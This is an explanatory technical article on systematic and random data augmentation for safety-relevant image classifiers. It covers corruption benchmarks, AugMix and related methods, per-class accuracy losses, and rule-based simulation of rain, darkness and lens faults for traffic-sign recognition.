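# Systematic and random data augmentation for safety-relevant image classifiers

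## What is varied, and how the variants are chosen

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as stop sign, yield sign or speed limit 50. Cars use classifiers to read road signs, and other machines use them to detect hazards, such as a person in the path of a forklift. They have to work in rain, fog, darkness and glare, but their training photographs mostly show clear days. Engineers therefore use data augmentation, which means altering existing photographs, for example by darkening them or drawing rain streaks on them, and adding the altered copies to the training set. In random augmentation, engineers draw the alterations and their strength at random, usually from a general-purpose list, while in systematic augmentation they choose them according to a plan, often one that starts from the conditions in which the machine will operate.

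To train a classifier, engineers collect images $x_1,\dots,x_N$, each with a correct label $y_i$. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its weights $\theta$, to make the average loss small:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the classifier's answer, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the answer gets further from the label. The sum includes only images in the collection. If every stop sign in the collection is shown in daylight, a classifier that mistakes stop signs at dusk for billboards can score as well as one that recognises them, and nothing in the procedure favours the better one. The failures can look strange to a person. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) shows photographs of cars with altered contrast, blur or added noise that people still recognise easily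 but that ResNet50, a widely used classifier, gets wrong.

Such an error matters for safety when it can lead to harm. A car may drive into a junction because its classifier mistook a stop sign for an advertisement, even though nothing has broken and the software has run as written. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, places this kind of risk under "operational safety", which covers missed detections and disturbances such as fog, rain, shadows and sunlight. It treats malfunctions separately, as "functional safety".

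Crash records show that the risk is real, though they concern whole driving systems rather than classifiers alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. This driver-assistance system relies only on cameras, and the regulator is concerned that it fails to detect when glare or airborne dust has degraded its view, or to warn the driver in time. In a follow-up letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the greatest distance at which the system can classify an object in each of four conditions: clear air, fog, smoke and glare. A safety engineer would want the same figures for a sign classifier.

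### Keeping the label true

Augmentation adds training images that nobody has to label. A transformation $\phi$, an operation that alters an image, turns the pair $(x_i, y_i)$ into $(\phi(x_i), y_i)$, leaving the label unchanged. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) identifies the key assumption of ordinary augmentation as the requirement that the label still be correct for the altered image.

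Darkening shows how the assumption can fail. Halving the brightness of every pixel in a noon photograph of a stop sign makes it look like a dull evening, and anyone can still read the sign. Multiplying the original brightness by 0.02 instead leaves only levels 0 to 5 in an ordinary image file, where brightness runs from 0 to 255, and the picture looks black on a normal screen. The label "stop" still correctly describes the photographed object, but nobody could get it from the picture, and training on the pair pushes the classifier towards answering "stop" for nearly black images.

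Whether a transformation is harmless depends on its strength as well as its kind. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) gives the example of shifting an image, where a small shift is safe but a large one can push the object out of the frame. *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017) adds that a harmful transformation usually makes the image unrecognisable and almost never turns one class into another, such as a plane into a car. Traffic signs can change class more easily, since mirroring a "keep right" sign produces a legible "keep left" sign that is still labelled "keep right".

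Hu and colleagues measured where people stop recognising things. They showed about 2,000 participants original and altered images for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether the picture contained a car. To compare frost with blur on one scale, they used a measure of visual change,

$$\Delta_v = 1 - \mathrm{VIF},$$

where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visible information survives. They set $\Delta_v$ to 0 for changes that nobody can see or that improve the picture. On photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, human accuracy dropped significantly beyond 0.84 for added frost, 0.98 for defocus blur and only 0.48 for random colour changes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, the limit for frost was 0.61. Hu and colleagues accordingly treat the limits as specific to a task, a transformation and a source of images. An engineer working on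 road signs could borrow the method but would have to measure again, and telling a 30 from an 80 is probably harder than spotting a car.

Another option is to lower the label's confidence as the image degrades, for example by labelling a degraded stop sign "stop" with 60 per cent confidence. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) describes how researchers used a study of human vision to set the confidence for partly hidden objects. People's accuracy stays high under mild to moderate occlusion and then falls steeply towards guessing. Comparable studies exist for noise, blur, contrast and rotation, but this list does not include rain or fog.

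Models can recognize some distorted images better than people can. In *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of artificial distortions, the best current model far outperformed the best human observer on some kinds of distortion, including images covered with stickers. An image too distorted for people to recognize may therefore still hold usable information, although people cannot check its label by looking at it.

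### Three choices on one stop sign

The distinction between systematic and random augmentation combines three separate decisions: which conditions to vary, how to choose their values, and whether the classifier's mistakes influence which variants are chosen next. The same noon photograph of a stop sign can illustrate all three.

Generic augmentation would flip, crop, slightly rotate and shift the colours of a photograph of a sign, much as it would for a picture of a cat. Augmentation chosen for the application would simulate dusk, fog, a low sun behind the sign, dirt on the lens and greater distance. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) formalises this distinction. It splits an image into the object itself, noise, and features that vary with the setting. Some of these setting-dependent features help to predict the label everywhere, while others only happened to accompany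 it in the training data. Generic augmentation mostly varies the noise, whereas targeted augmentation varies the accidental features and preserves the helpful ones. For microscope slides of tissue, that means varying the colour of the stain.

An application's list of transformations has to come from knowledge of where the machine will work, because removing the harmless items from a generic list narrows it very little. Hu and colleagues tried a similar kind of filtering when they checked 50 transformations, taken from a software library and a robustness benchmark, against CV-HAZOP, a checklist of ways computer vision can go wrong with hazardous results. They classed 45 of the 50 as safety-related.

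For vehicles, the conditions to vary can come from a standard description called the operational design domain (ODD). It states the conditions under which the makers designed the system to work safely, such as weather, geography and time of day. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides the ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which records how the parameters constrain one another. For example, "driving at night in rainy weather" becomes a time between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. with precipitation and cloud cover both above zero. An international standard, *Road Vehicles*, sets requirements for writing such a taxonomy. An engineer can use the taxonomy to build a condition space, which is the list of conditions to vary in the images and the values each can take. However,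 experts usually write the ODD early in development, and Christensen and colleagues consider some links between parameters almost impossible to define in advance, for example where they depend on the weather. A plan built on the ODD will also omit any condition the experts forgot. Camera faults, such as poor focus, may be missing too, since the ODD describes the surroundings.

The need to cover the ODD is also much of the reason for altering images. *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (2024) notes that a company short of foggy pictures might have to send its fleet to a foggier region. It instead uses transformations that turn a clear picture into one from a chosen part of the ODD, using a depth map, which records how far away each point is. The added fog can then fade the houses behind a nearby stop sign while leaving the sign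 red.

Once the conditions are listed, the engineer has to choose values for them. Suppose the conditions are light, fog, lens dirt and distance, with five levels each. The simplest method is to draw each value independently and evenly from its range, which *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (2019) lists as uniform domain randomization. A full grid takes every combination, which makes $5^4 = 625$ versions of one photograph. A covering scheme needs only 25 versions, chosen so that every pair of levels from two different conditions, such as thickest fog with dirtiest lens, occurs at least once. This gives full t-way coverage for $t=2$, where t-way coverage is the share of all combinations of $t$ condition values that a dataset contains. Twenty-five versions drawn at random would miss about 36 per cent of the pairs on average.

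The grid and the covering scheme both choose variants without regard to the classifier. An engineer can instead run the current classifier on the altered stop signs, find that it handles fog and distance separately but fails when they are combined, and add more pictures of distant signs in fog. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) describes one such procedure, which adds examples in every round that are hard for the current model. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) is named after this approach, since a counterexample is a generated image that the current model gets wrong.

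In practice, methods mix these options. Hu and colleagues chose their conditions systematically, from a hazard checklist, but drew the strengths at random. AutoAugment, a well-known training method, starts from a generic list of transformations and learns which to use from their effect on accuracy on held-out images. TrivialAugment picks from the same list at random, and AugMix blends several altered copies of an image. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reports that both later outperformed AutoAugment, so feedback from the model evidently does not guarantee a better result.

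The term "rule-based" can be confusing because Siedel and colleagues use it to include random flips and crops. They call a transformation rule-based if image-processing code written by a person performs it, and learned if a model trained on images does. Rule-based fog can therefore have a random density, and a search for errors can guide a learned snowfall transformation.

### Synthetic corruptions and real bad weather

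To find out whether any of this helped, researchers need test images of bad conditions, and the same shortage of photographs gets in the way. Most of them therefore degrade clean test images too. Such a degradation is a corruption, and its graded strength is the severity. The usual model is ImageNet-C, which has five severities for each corruption and whose 19 kinds fall into noise, blur, weather and digital faults. Corruption robustness, in the definition that Siedel and colleagues take from the benchmark's creators, is

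$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big],$$

that is, the accuracy of classifier $f$ on images $x$ from the data $D$ after corruption $c$, averaged over the set of corruptions $C$. For safety the averaging is awkward. A classifier with 95 per cent accuracy on fourteen corruptions and 20 per cent on fog scores a respectable 90.

Synthetic tests offer more control because every degraded image has a clean original, so researchers can measure the distortion directly, as *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out. But training and test images may come from similar code, and a classifier can learn the artifacts of that code, a risk that photographs of real weather do not carry. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) warns that classifiers trained on ImageNet-C or other augmentations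 can overfit to particular corruptions, and points to a second benchmark with ten new kinds of corruption.

Researchers have disagreed about whether scores on synthetic corruptions predict performance in real conditions. Taori and colleagues suggested that the two are largely unrelated. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) tested this with 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every measure that helped on ImageNet-C, including larger models and more varied augmentation, also helped on the real blur. This is decent evidence for blur, which is among the easier conditions to imitate, but weak evidence for conditions such as a wet road at night.

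In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of giving one answer per image. They took models trained on Cityscapes, a set of ordinary street photographs, and scored each one on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of photographs of similar streets in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Across models, the average synthetic score and the real score had a correlation of 0.759, out of a maximum of 1. The researchers conclude that there is no need to photograph real bad weather.

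Their own breakdown by condition supports a weaker claim than that. The correlation for snow was 0.867, although the synthetic snow does not look much like real snow. For fog it was 0.349. Synthetic frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals on the image, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. For night the correlation was 0.270, which is low, as expected, because the benchmark's "brightness" corruption makes images brighter. These correlations only compare models with one another, so even the 0.867 for snow does not show how often the best model fails in snow. Agnihotri and colleagues also did not test classifiers, so for sign recognition their figures are only a reason for caution.

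## Broad random augmentation on general image corruptions

Blurring some of the training images helps a sign classifier cope with blurred pictures less than one would hope. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, describe an earlier experiment in which training on one type of blur did not protect a classifier against other types, and training on several could slightly lower its performance. A comparison of people and networks on noisy and distorted images produced a similar result. Networks seem to memorise the look of the particular degradation they train on, so a classifier trained on simulated fog may cope with the fog from that one program and little else.

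Random augmentation alters images in many different ways, which is meant to keep the classifier from memorising any single alteration. It requires no knowledge of weather or cameras and very few resources.

### How three methods draw their operations

The main methods grew out of AutoAugment, which searches for good augmentation operations. According to *TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021), this search took more than half a year of computing on one GPU for CIFAR-10 alone.

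*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) reduces the search to two numbers, the number of operations $N$ and their shared strength $M$. It uses 14 operations, including rotating, shearing and shifting the image, changing its brightness, contrast, colour or sharpness, and leaving it unchanged. For each training image, the program draws $N$ operations, each with probability $1/14$, and applies them in turn at strength $M$. With $N=2$ there are $14^2=196$ possible sequences. A stop sign might be rotated and paler on one pass through the training set, and shifted and too sharp on the next. The engineer tries a few values of $N$ and $M$ and keeps the pair that does best on held-out images.

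This method raised a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.3 to 77.6 per cent, matching the result of AutoAugment's compute-intensive search. On photographs of house numbers, which resemble speed-limit signs more than most ImageNet images do, it raised a different network's accuracy from 96.9 to 98.3 per cent. Cubuk and colleagues also found that larger networks and training sets work best with stronger augmentation, so a setting tuned on a small trial may be too weak for the final system.

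TrivialAugment does not need even those two numbers. It picks one operation and one of 31 strength levels at random, then applies the operation at that strength. With this method, ResNet-50 reached 78.1 per cent on ImageNet without tuning, slightly better than with either predecessor. These figures all come from undamaged test photographs, so they do not measure accuracy on corrupted images.

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, aimed at bad conditions directly. Their program runs each image $x$ through three separate chains of one to three random operations. It blends the three results with random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, then blends the outcome with the original, using another random weight $m$:

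$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x)$$

A long chain of operations can wreck an image, and the blending keeps the original partly visible. The program makes two such blends, $x'$ and $x''$, and adds a penalty to the training loss when the classifier answers differently on the three versions:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p;\,p';\,p'')$$

Here $p$, $p'$ and $p''$ are the classifier's class probabilities for $x$, $x'$ and $x''$, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. The Jensen–Shannon divergence JS measures how far the three distributions lie from their average, and is zero when they are identical.

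Most of the benefit comes from the variety of the augmentations. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave an error rate of 26.9 per cent. Random chains alone reduced it to 17.0 per cent, adding the blending reduced it to 13.1, and adding the penalty as well reduced it to 11.2.

### What ImageNet-C measures

The standard ImageNet-C score uses 15 of the benchmark's 19 corruptions, the other four being extras for further experiments. With five severities each, that makes 75 degraded versions of every test image. Hendrycks and Dietterich count a classifier's errors $E_{s,c}$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$ and divide by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

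$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error is the average of the scores for the 15 corruptions. A score of 67 for fog means that the classifier makes about two thirds as many errors as AlexNet on foggy images. It does not directly give the share of foggy images that the classifier gets wrong.

Four of the 15 corruptions are weather conditions, namely snow, frost, fog and brightness. The fog is a random cloud texture, different for each image, that fades near and far signs equally, whereas real fog fades far signs more. Rain, glare and darkness are missing, although Gaussian noise reproduces one effect of night because cameras produce it in low light. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* points out that a severity of 3 can mean quite different amounts of distortion for different corruptions,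 so the average mixes mild conditions with harsh ones.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, since the benchmark should show how a classifier handles the unfamiliar. For AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly removed contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness changes from the list of operations, and used no blur or noise. They applied the same restriction to AutoAugment and to a version that drew its operations at random. The corruption errors for ResNet-50, where lower is better, were:

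| Training | Snow | Frost | Fog | Brightness | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86 | 81 | 75 | 65 | 80.6 |
| Random draws, no blending | 81 | 77 | 72 | 61 | 76.1 |
| AutoAugment | 79 | 75 | 64 | 56 | 72.7 |
| AugMix | 75 | 72 | 67 | 58 | 68.4 |

AugMix lowered the error in every column without any weather in its training images, and it also lowered the error on clean images, from 23.9 to 22.4 per cent. But the weather errors fell by 7 to 11 points, less than those for motion blur (84 to 66) or contrast (79 to 58). AutoAugment did better than AugMix on fog and brightness, so a learned choice of operations can work better than a random one.

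AugMix also improved stability and calibration, which matter for a machine that acts on its classifier's answers. In sequences where an image changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by getting brighter, the rate at which the answer flipped between frames fell from 57.2 to 37.4 per cent of AlexNet's. Averaged over four networks, the calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 23.0 to 8.5 per cent. A well-calibrated classifier that reports 70 per cent confidence is right 70 per cent of the time, and a car needs this reliability if it is to slow down when confidence is low. None of these test images showed real weather, though researchers have since tried AugMix on traffic signs in snow and rain.

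### Similarity in disguise

Even without the overlapping operations, the remaining augmentations can produce images that resemble a test corruption. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) demonstrated this with motion blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained several classifiers without motion blur and tested them all on it. Operations that move the image, such as shifting, helped a great deal, while colour changes did not help at all. Shifting helped because AugMix-style blending lays shifted copies of an image over one another, and the result looks like a blur. This makes AugMix's large gain on motion blur less surprising.

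To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues describe each transformation $\phi$ by its average effect inside a trained network. They take the network's last hidden layer, a list of numbers $g(x)$ for each image $x$, and record how the transformation shifts it:

$$v(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[g(\phi(x))-g(x)\big]$$

Two transformations with similar shifts $v$ look alike to the network, even if their code has nothing in common. The minimal sample distance then compares a corruption with the single closest alteration in a sample $A$ from the augmentation scheme:

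$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{\phi\in A}\big\|v(\phi)-\bar v_c\big\|$$

Here $\bar v_c$ is the corruption's average shift. The sample contained 100,000 alterations, and the averages covered 100 images and 100 random instances of the corruption.

A mixing experiment justifies taking the minimum, even though one lucky alteration out of 100,000 can make the distance small. Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (stray bright and dark pixels), tested them on impulse noise, and lowered the share of noise in the mixture. The error stayed low until that share was almost zero, so a classifier apparently needs only occasional examples that resemble the test condition. A more conventional distance, between the average augmentation and the average corruption, predicted the error badly because it grew steadily as the noise became rarer.

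They then built 512 augmentation schemes from every combination of nine basic operations, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with each, and compared distance with error. For 12 of the 15 corruptions the rank correlation exceeded 0.6, where 1 would mean that distance and error rank the schemes identically. It was 0.68 for fog, 0.66 for frost and 0.65 for snow. The exceptions were pixelation, JPEG compression and brightness, the last at only 0.27. Mintun and colleagues suspect that brightness varies too much between images for their measure to capture it. The distance is therefore a poor guide to whether a training set for road signs covers changes in light.

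A scheme with more operations offers more variety, but it is also more likely to include something close to any given corruption, so either variety or similarity could explain the correlation. To separate the two, Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 AugMix alterations, ranked them by their distance to the test corruptions, and trained on equally large subsets from either end of the ranking. Compared with ordinary AugMix, the closest alterations improved accuracy by around 1 per cent and the most distant ones reduced it by around 5 per cent, so similarity has an effect of its own.

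That difference of only 1 per cent favours broad mixtures. Ordinary AugMix rarely draws the most helpful alterations, yet it does nearly as well as a scheme that draws nothing else. An engineer can therefore add dusk, dirt and rain to the mixture and lose very little performance on fog. Broad mixtures can also cause problems, however. In *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, Cho and Chunara (2025) show that random augmentations can interfere with one another and distort what the network has learned, much as networks forget an old task when they train on a new one. They propose a correction that makes random augmentation generalise better.

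### When the test resembles nothing in training

If resemblance explains the gains on ImageNet-C, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions from common image filters and noise generators, and kept the ten that lay farthest from ImageNet-C by their measure. They chose the severities so that an ordinarily trained classifier would find the new set about as hard as the old one. The error rates below are plain percentages for ResNet-50, without the division by AlexNet's errors:

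| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar set | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which adds random noise to square patches of the image, score equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps well over half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of it. This is probably because AugMix covers a broader range of changes. Patch Gaussian's noise resembles the several noise-like corruptions in ImageNet-C and little else, whereas a mixture of rotations, shifts and colour effects is more likely to resemble a new corruption. DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through an image-processing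 network whose internals have been altered, also keeps more than half of its gain when combined with AugMix.

Five models whose robustness came mainly from other factors, such as more training data or a different architecture, did not consistently perform worse on the new set, so the set was not simply harder.

The averages hide large differences between corruptions here too. On a corruption called inverse sparkles, the strongest combination reduced the baseline's error only from 76.7 to 74.3 per cent. Without two of the ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored about the same as the baseline. Mintun and colleagues mention glare as a condition that might cause a driving system with good benchmark scores to fail. An engineer who knows the road has reason to include images of a low sun behind a sign, which a random scheme would produce only by chance.

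### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have raised the scores considerably. Siedel and colleagues, some of them at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, combined TrivialAugment with two other sources of variety. About half of their training images came from a stock of one million pictures made by a generative model. They also repainted a share of the images in the style of 1,000 paintings. The repainting takes a network's internal description $c$ of the image and gives it the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the description $s$ of a painting:

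$$\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s)$$

A decoder then turns the result back into an image that largely keeps the object's shape but has a new texture. Replacing the texture made generated images much worse on the usual measure of realism, but more useful for training. Siedel and colleagues think that generated images have good shapes but flawed textures, so a painting's texture does less harm than the original one.

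On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, accuracy on the 15 standard corruptions was 24.7 per cent with basic training, 39.6 with TrivialAugment and 49.3 with the full method. On the dissimilar corruptions, accuracy was 31.0, 37.4 and 44.7 per cent. The gains over basic training were again smaller on the dissimilar corruptions, but the full method's gain was still substantial, at 13.7 points compared with 24.6. These results are the best of three runs, and repainting multiplied the training time by about 2.6. Longer training raised the full method's accuracy on the standard corruptions to 50.2 per cent, which set a record for the benchmark but left about half of the corrupted images misclassified.

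Adding more randomness sometimes reduced robustness. This happened when Siedel and colleagues added Mixup and CutMix, which combine pairs of training images, and earlier when Hendrycks and colleagues applied AugMix on top of Mixup.

The most recent comparison complicates the picture. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, on the dissimilar corruptions and on a third set that takes the scene's three-dimensional layout into account. They also tried an addition of their own, S&D. Early in training, it checks which of the network's first filters respond in the same way to clean and corrupted versions of an image, keeps those, and replaces the rest with flipped and shuffled copies. The scores are mean corruption errors relative to AlexNet:

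| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar set | 3D corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 | 75.5 | 67.5 |
| AugMix with S&D | 68.1 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| TrivialAugment with S&D | 67.7 | 75.7 | 66.3 |

TrivialAugment's gain falls from 6.4 points on ImageNet-C to 3.9 on the dissimilar set, as Mintun and colleagues would predict, but AugMix's gain rises from 3.9 to 4.6. Gains therefore tend to shrink on dissimilar corruptions, but the size of the effect depends on the method and the training set-up. TrivialAugment's usual list also includes brightness and contrast changes, both of which are in ImageNet-C, so part of its lead there may come from this overlap. S&D clearly helps both methods on ImageNet-C but makes both slightly worse on the dissimilar set, a decline that testing only on ImageNet-C would have missed.

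Yang and colleagues also applied S&D to six segmentation models for street scenes. It raised their scores on synthetic corruptions by 3.0 to 6.3 points, but in real fog, rain, snow and darkness, the average scores of four of the six changed by no more than 0.3 points. Although S&D is not augmentation and these models are not classifiers, the gap is a reason for caution when choosing a method by its benchmark score.

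*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) shows one way to keep overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions from inflating robustness results. The researchers trained each classifier to detect abnormal images twice, once with all augmentations and once without the zoom and lighting changes that resembled their tests. They drew conclusions about robustness only from the second version, even though the first did better on clean images. A team building a sign classifier could similarly leave fog out of one training run, test that version on fog, and treat the result as a rough forecast of performance under unanticipated conditions.

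The choice of network may matter more than the choice of augmentation. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) notes that a model pretrained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned can be substantially more robust than one trained from scratch. In experiments by Siedel and colleagues, a pretrained vision transformer, fine-tuned on TinyImageNet with only basic augmentation, classified 54.6 per cent of the corrupted images correctly, more than their best model trained from scratch. Its pretraining on ImageNet gave it an advantage, because TinyImageNet is drawn from that dataset. Augmentation still helped, and their full method raised the transformer's accuracy to 62.0 per cent.

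### Better on average, worse for one class

Random augmentation can make a classifier worse at recognising some classes even when it raises overall accuracy. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported this for ImageNet in 2022, and Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, examined it on smaller datasets. They trained networks with random cropping, which keeps part of each image and enlarges it, and increased the portion removed in small steps. Average accuracy typically rose at first, then fell and levelled off, but accuracy on individual classes diverged much earlier. In a set of clothing photographs, accuracy on sandals rose until the crop removed 36 per cent of the image's height and width, peaking at 99.4 per cent. Accuracy on coats started to fall from 86 per cent when the crop removed only 10 per cent, and was close to zero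 when it removed 43 per cent.

The cause is again that the label may no longer fit the augmented image. A piece of a sandal still looks like a sandal, while a piece of a coat could belong to a dress or a shirt. Speed-limit signs are probably more like coats. If a crop removes the first digit of a "30", the remaining zero and part of the red rim fit an "80" equally well, but the label is still 30. A stop sign probably stays recognisable under stronger augmentation because of its colour and shape.

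Augmentation can cause a small but systematic loss of accuracy in some classes. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024), stronger random cropping reduced the average accuracy of 104 underrepresented ImageNet classes by 0.6 per cent. Augmentation can also leave rare classes further behind common ones. *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026) reports an experiment on cat and dog breeds, some with very few training pictures. Without augmentation, accuracy was 12.8 points lower on the rare breeds than on the common ones. Traditional augmentation widened this gap by 15.7 per cent, to nearly 15 points.

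When classifying road signs, some errors are much more dangerous than others. Suppose a classifier distinguishes 50 equally common signs, and a new augmentation scheme raises accuracy by one percentage point on 49 of them but lowers it by 20 points on stop signs. Average accuracy rises by 0.58 points, and a team that looks only at the average will adopt the scheme. Safety-critical classes may also be rare in the training data, as a person lying in front of a forklift surely is, and then even a large drop in their accuracy barely changes the average.

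Accuracy losses in individual classes are fairly easy to fix once someone has noticed them. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* found that changing the augmentation strength for a few classes improved accuracy on the classes that had lost it. To find such losses, Angelakis and Rass suggest training a few models at each of several strengths and plotting each class's accuracy separately. By using coarser steps and fewer repeats, they trained 112 models instead of the 1,860 a full study would have needed, and the trends for each class were still visible.

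## Rule-based weather, lighting and camera faults for traffic signs

RandAugment and TrivialAugment have no operations that simulate rain in front of a sign, a low sun behind it or dirt on the lens. Engineers can add these conditions to their training set with image processing, but they first have to decide which conditions to simulate. For traffic signs, a German group started from weather, light and dirt, while an Italian group started from the parts of a camera that can fail.

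### A benchmark filmed in daylight

Both groups use the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of 51,840 small photographs in 43 classes. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues cut the photographs from about ten hours of video, filmed from a car in March, October and November 2010 (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). Each physical sign contributes 30 images from a single approach by the car. All 30 go into the same set, either training or test, so that a classifier can't gain points by recognising a particular sign it has already seen.

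All images in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) come from video filmed during the day. The annotation files record each sign's class and position but not the weather or light (Institut für Neuroinformatik, *GTSRB dataset*). A GTSRB score is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier works in heavy rain, and no evidence of how well it works at night.

Scores have been high since the 2011 competition, when a committee of neural networks classified 99.46 per cent of the test images correctly. The best human participant scored 99.22 per cent and the average one 98.84 per cent. The winning team had already augmented its training images with small random shifts, rotations and changes of size. Even so, more than 15 per cent of the committee's errors came from one right-of-way sign, in images so overexposed that its yellow centre had mostly disappeared. People rarely misread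 that sign, because they recognise its diamond shape. They struggle more with low-resolution speed limit signs, and speed limits accounted for over 70 per cent of the best participant's errors.

### Listing what can spoil a picture

*Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), a case study on GTSRB, based its test conditions on what happens on the road. Light changes with the time of day, the season and the weather, signs get damaged or partly hidden, and cameras wear out or get dirty. Working at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, Jöckel and Kläs had already turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure in *Increasing Trust in Data-Driven Model Validation* (2019).

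Quality deficits, meaning anything that makes an image harder to read, fall into three groups according to where they arise. Dirt, graffiti, faded paint and snow affect the sign. Darkness, rain, haze and shadows belong to the surroundings, while steam on the lens, motion blur and poor focus belong to the camera. The list comes from published work and expert opinion, so it may be incomplete, but it includes the camera faults that a description of the operational design domain may leave out.

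In a companion paper, *Safe Traffic Sign Recognition through Data Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicles Software*, Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández (2019) programmed seven of these deficits: rain, darkness, backlight, motion blur, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens and steam on the lens. They worked through five steps for each deficit.

Each rule is based on how a fault looks in a photograph. Rain leaves streaks that differ slightly in length and direction. Dirt on a lens is far less regular, so the program draws it with simplex noise, a smooth random pattern. The program generates new streaks and stains for every image, which keeps the classifier from learning one fixed set. It makes motion blur by blending a shrunken copy of the image into the original, which gives a zoom-like smear.

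The next step is to set the parameters. Heavier rain produces more streaks, which are also longer and thicker. The wind and the direction of travel determine their slant, so rain of 11.1 millimetres per hour in still air looks different from rain of 33.3 millimetres per hour in a gale. GTSRB has no depth information, so the program roughly estimates a sign's distance from its size in the image.

In the third step the program draws two layers. The opacity layer gives each pixel $p$ a value $\alpha(p)$ between 0, where the deficit has no effect, and 1, where it hides the original completely. The colour layer $C(p)$ holds the colour of the dirt, steam or darkness. The fourth step blends both with the image $I$:

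$$I'(p)=\big(1-\alpha(p)\big)\,I(p)+\alpha(p)\,C(p)$$

Some deficits affect the sign differently from its background. Backlight from a low sun brightens the background and darkens the sign, so simulating it requires a separate colour layer for each. To find the sign's pixels, Jöckel and colleagues use GrabCut, an existing algorithm that separates an object from its background, given a rough estimate of the object's location. The estimate comes from the label, since an image labelled "stop" must contain an octagon.

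### One sign, dirty, at night, through a steamed-up lens

The last step combines deficits, and their order matters. Jöckel and Kläs apply deficits of the sign first, then those of the surroundings, then those of the camera, the same order in which light reaches them on its way to the sensor. Jöckel and Seifert explain in a blog post that if a program adds dirt on the lens before rain, the rain streaks appear in front of the dirt, although the dirt is closer to the camera.

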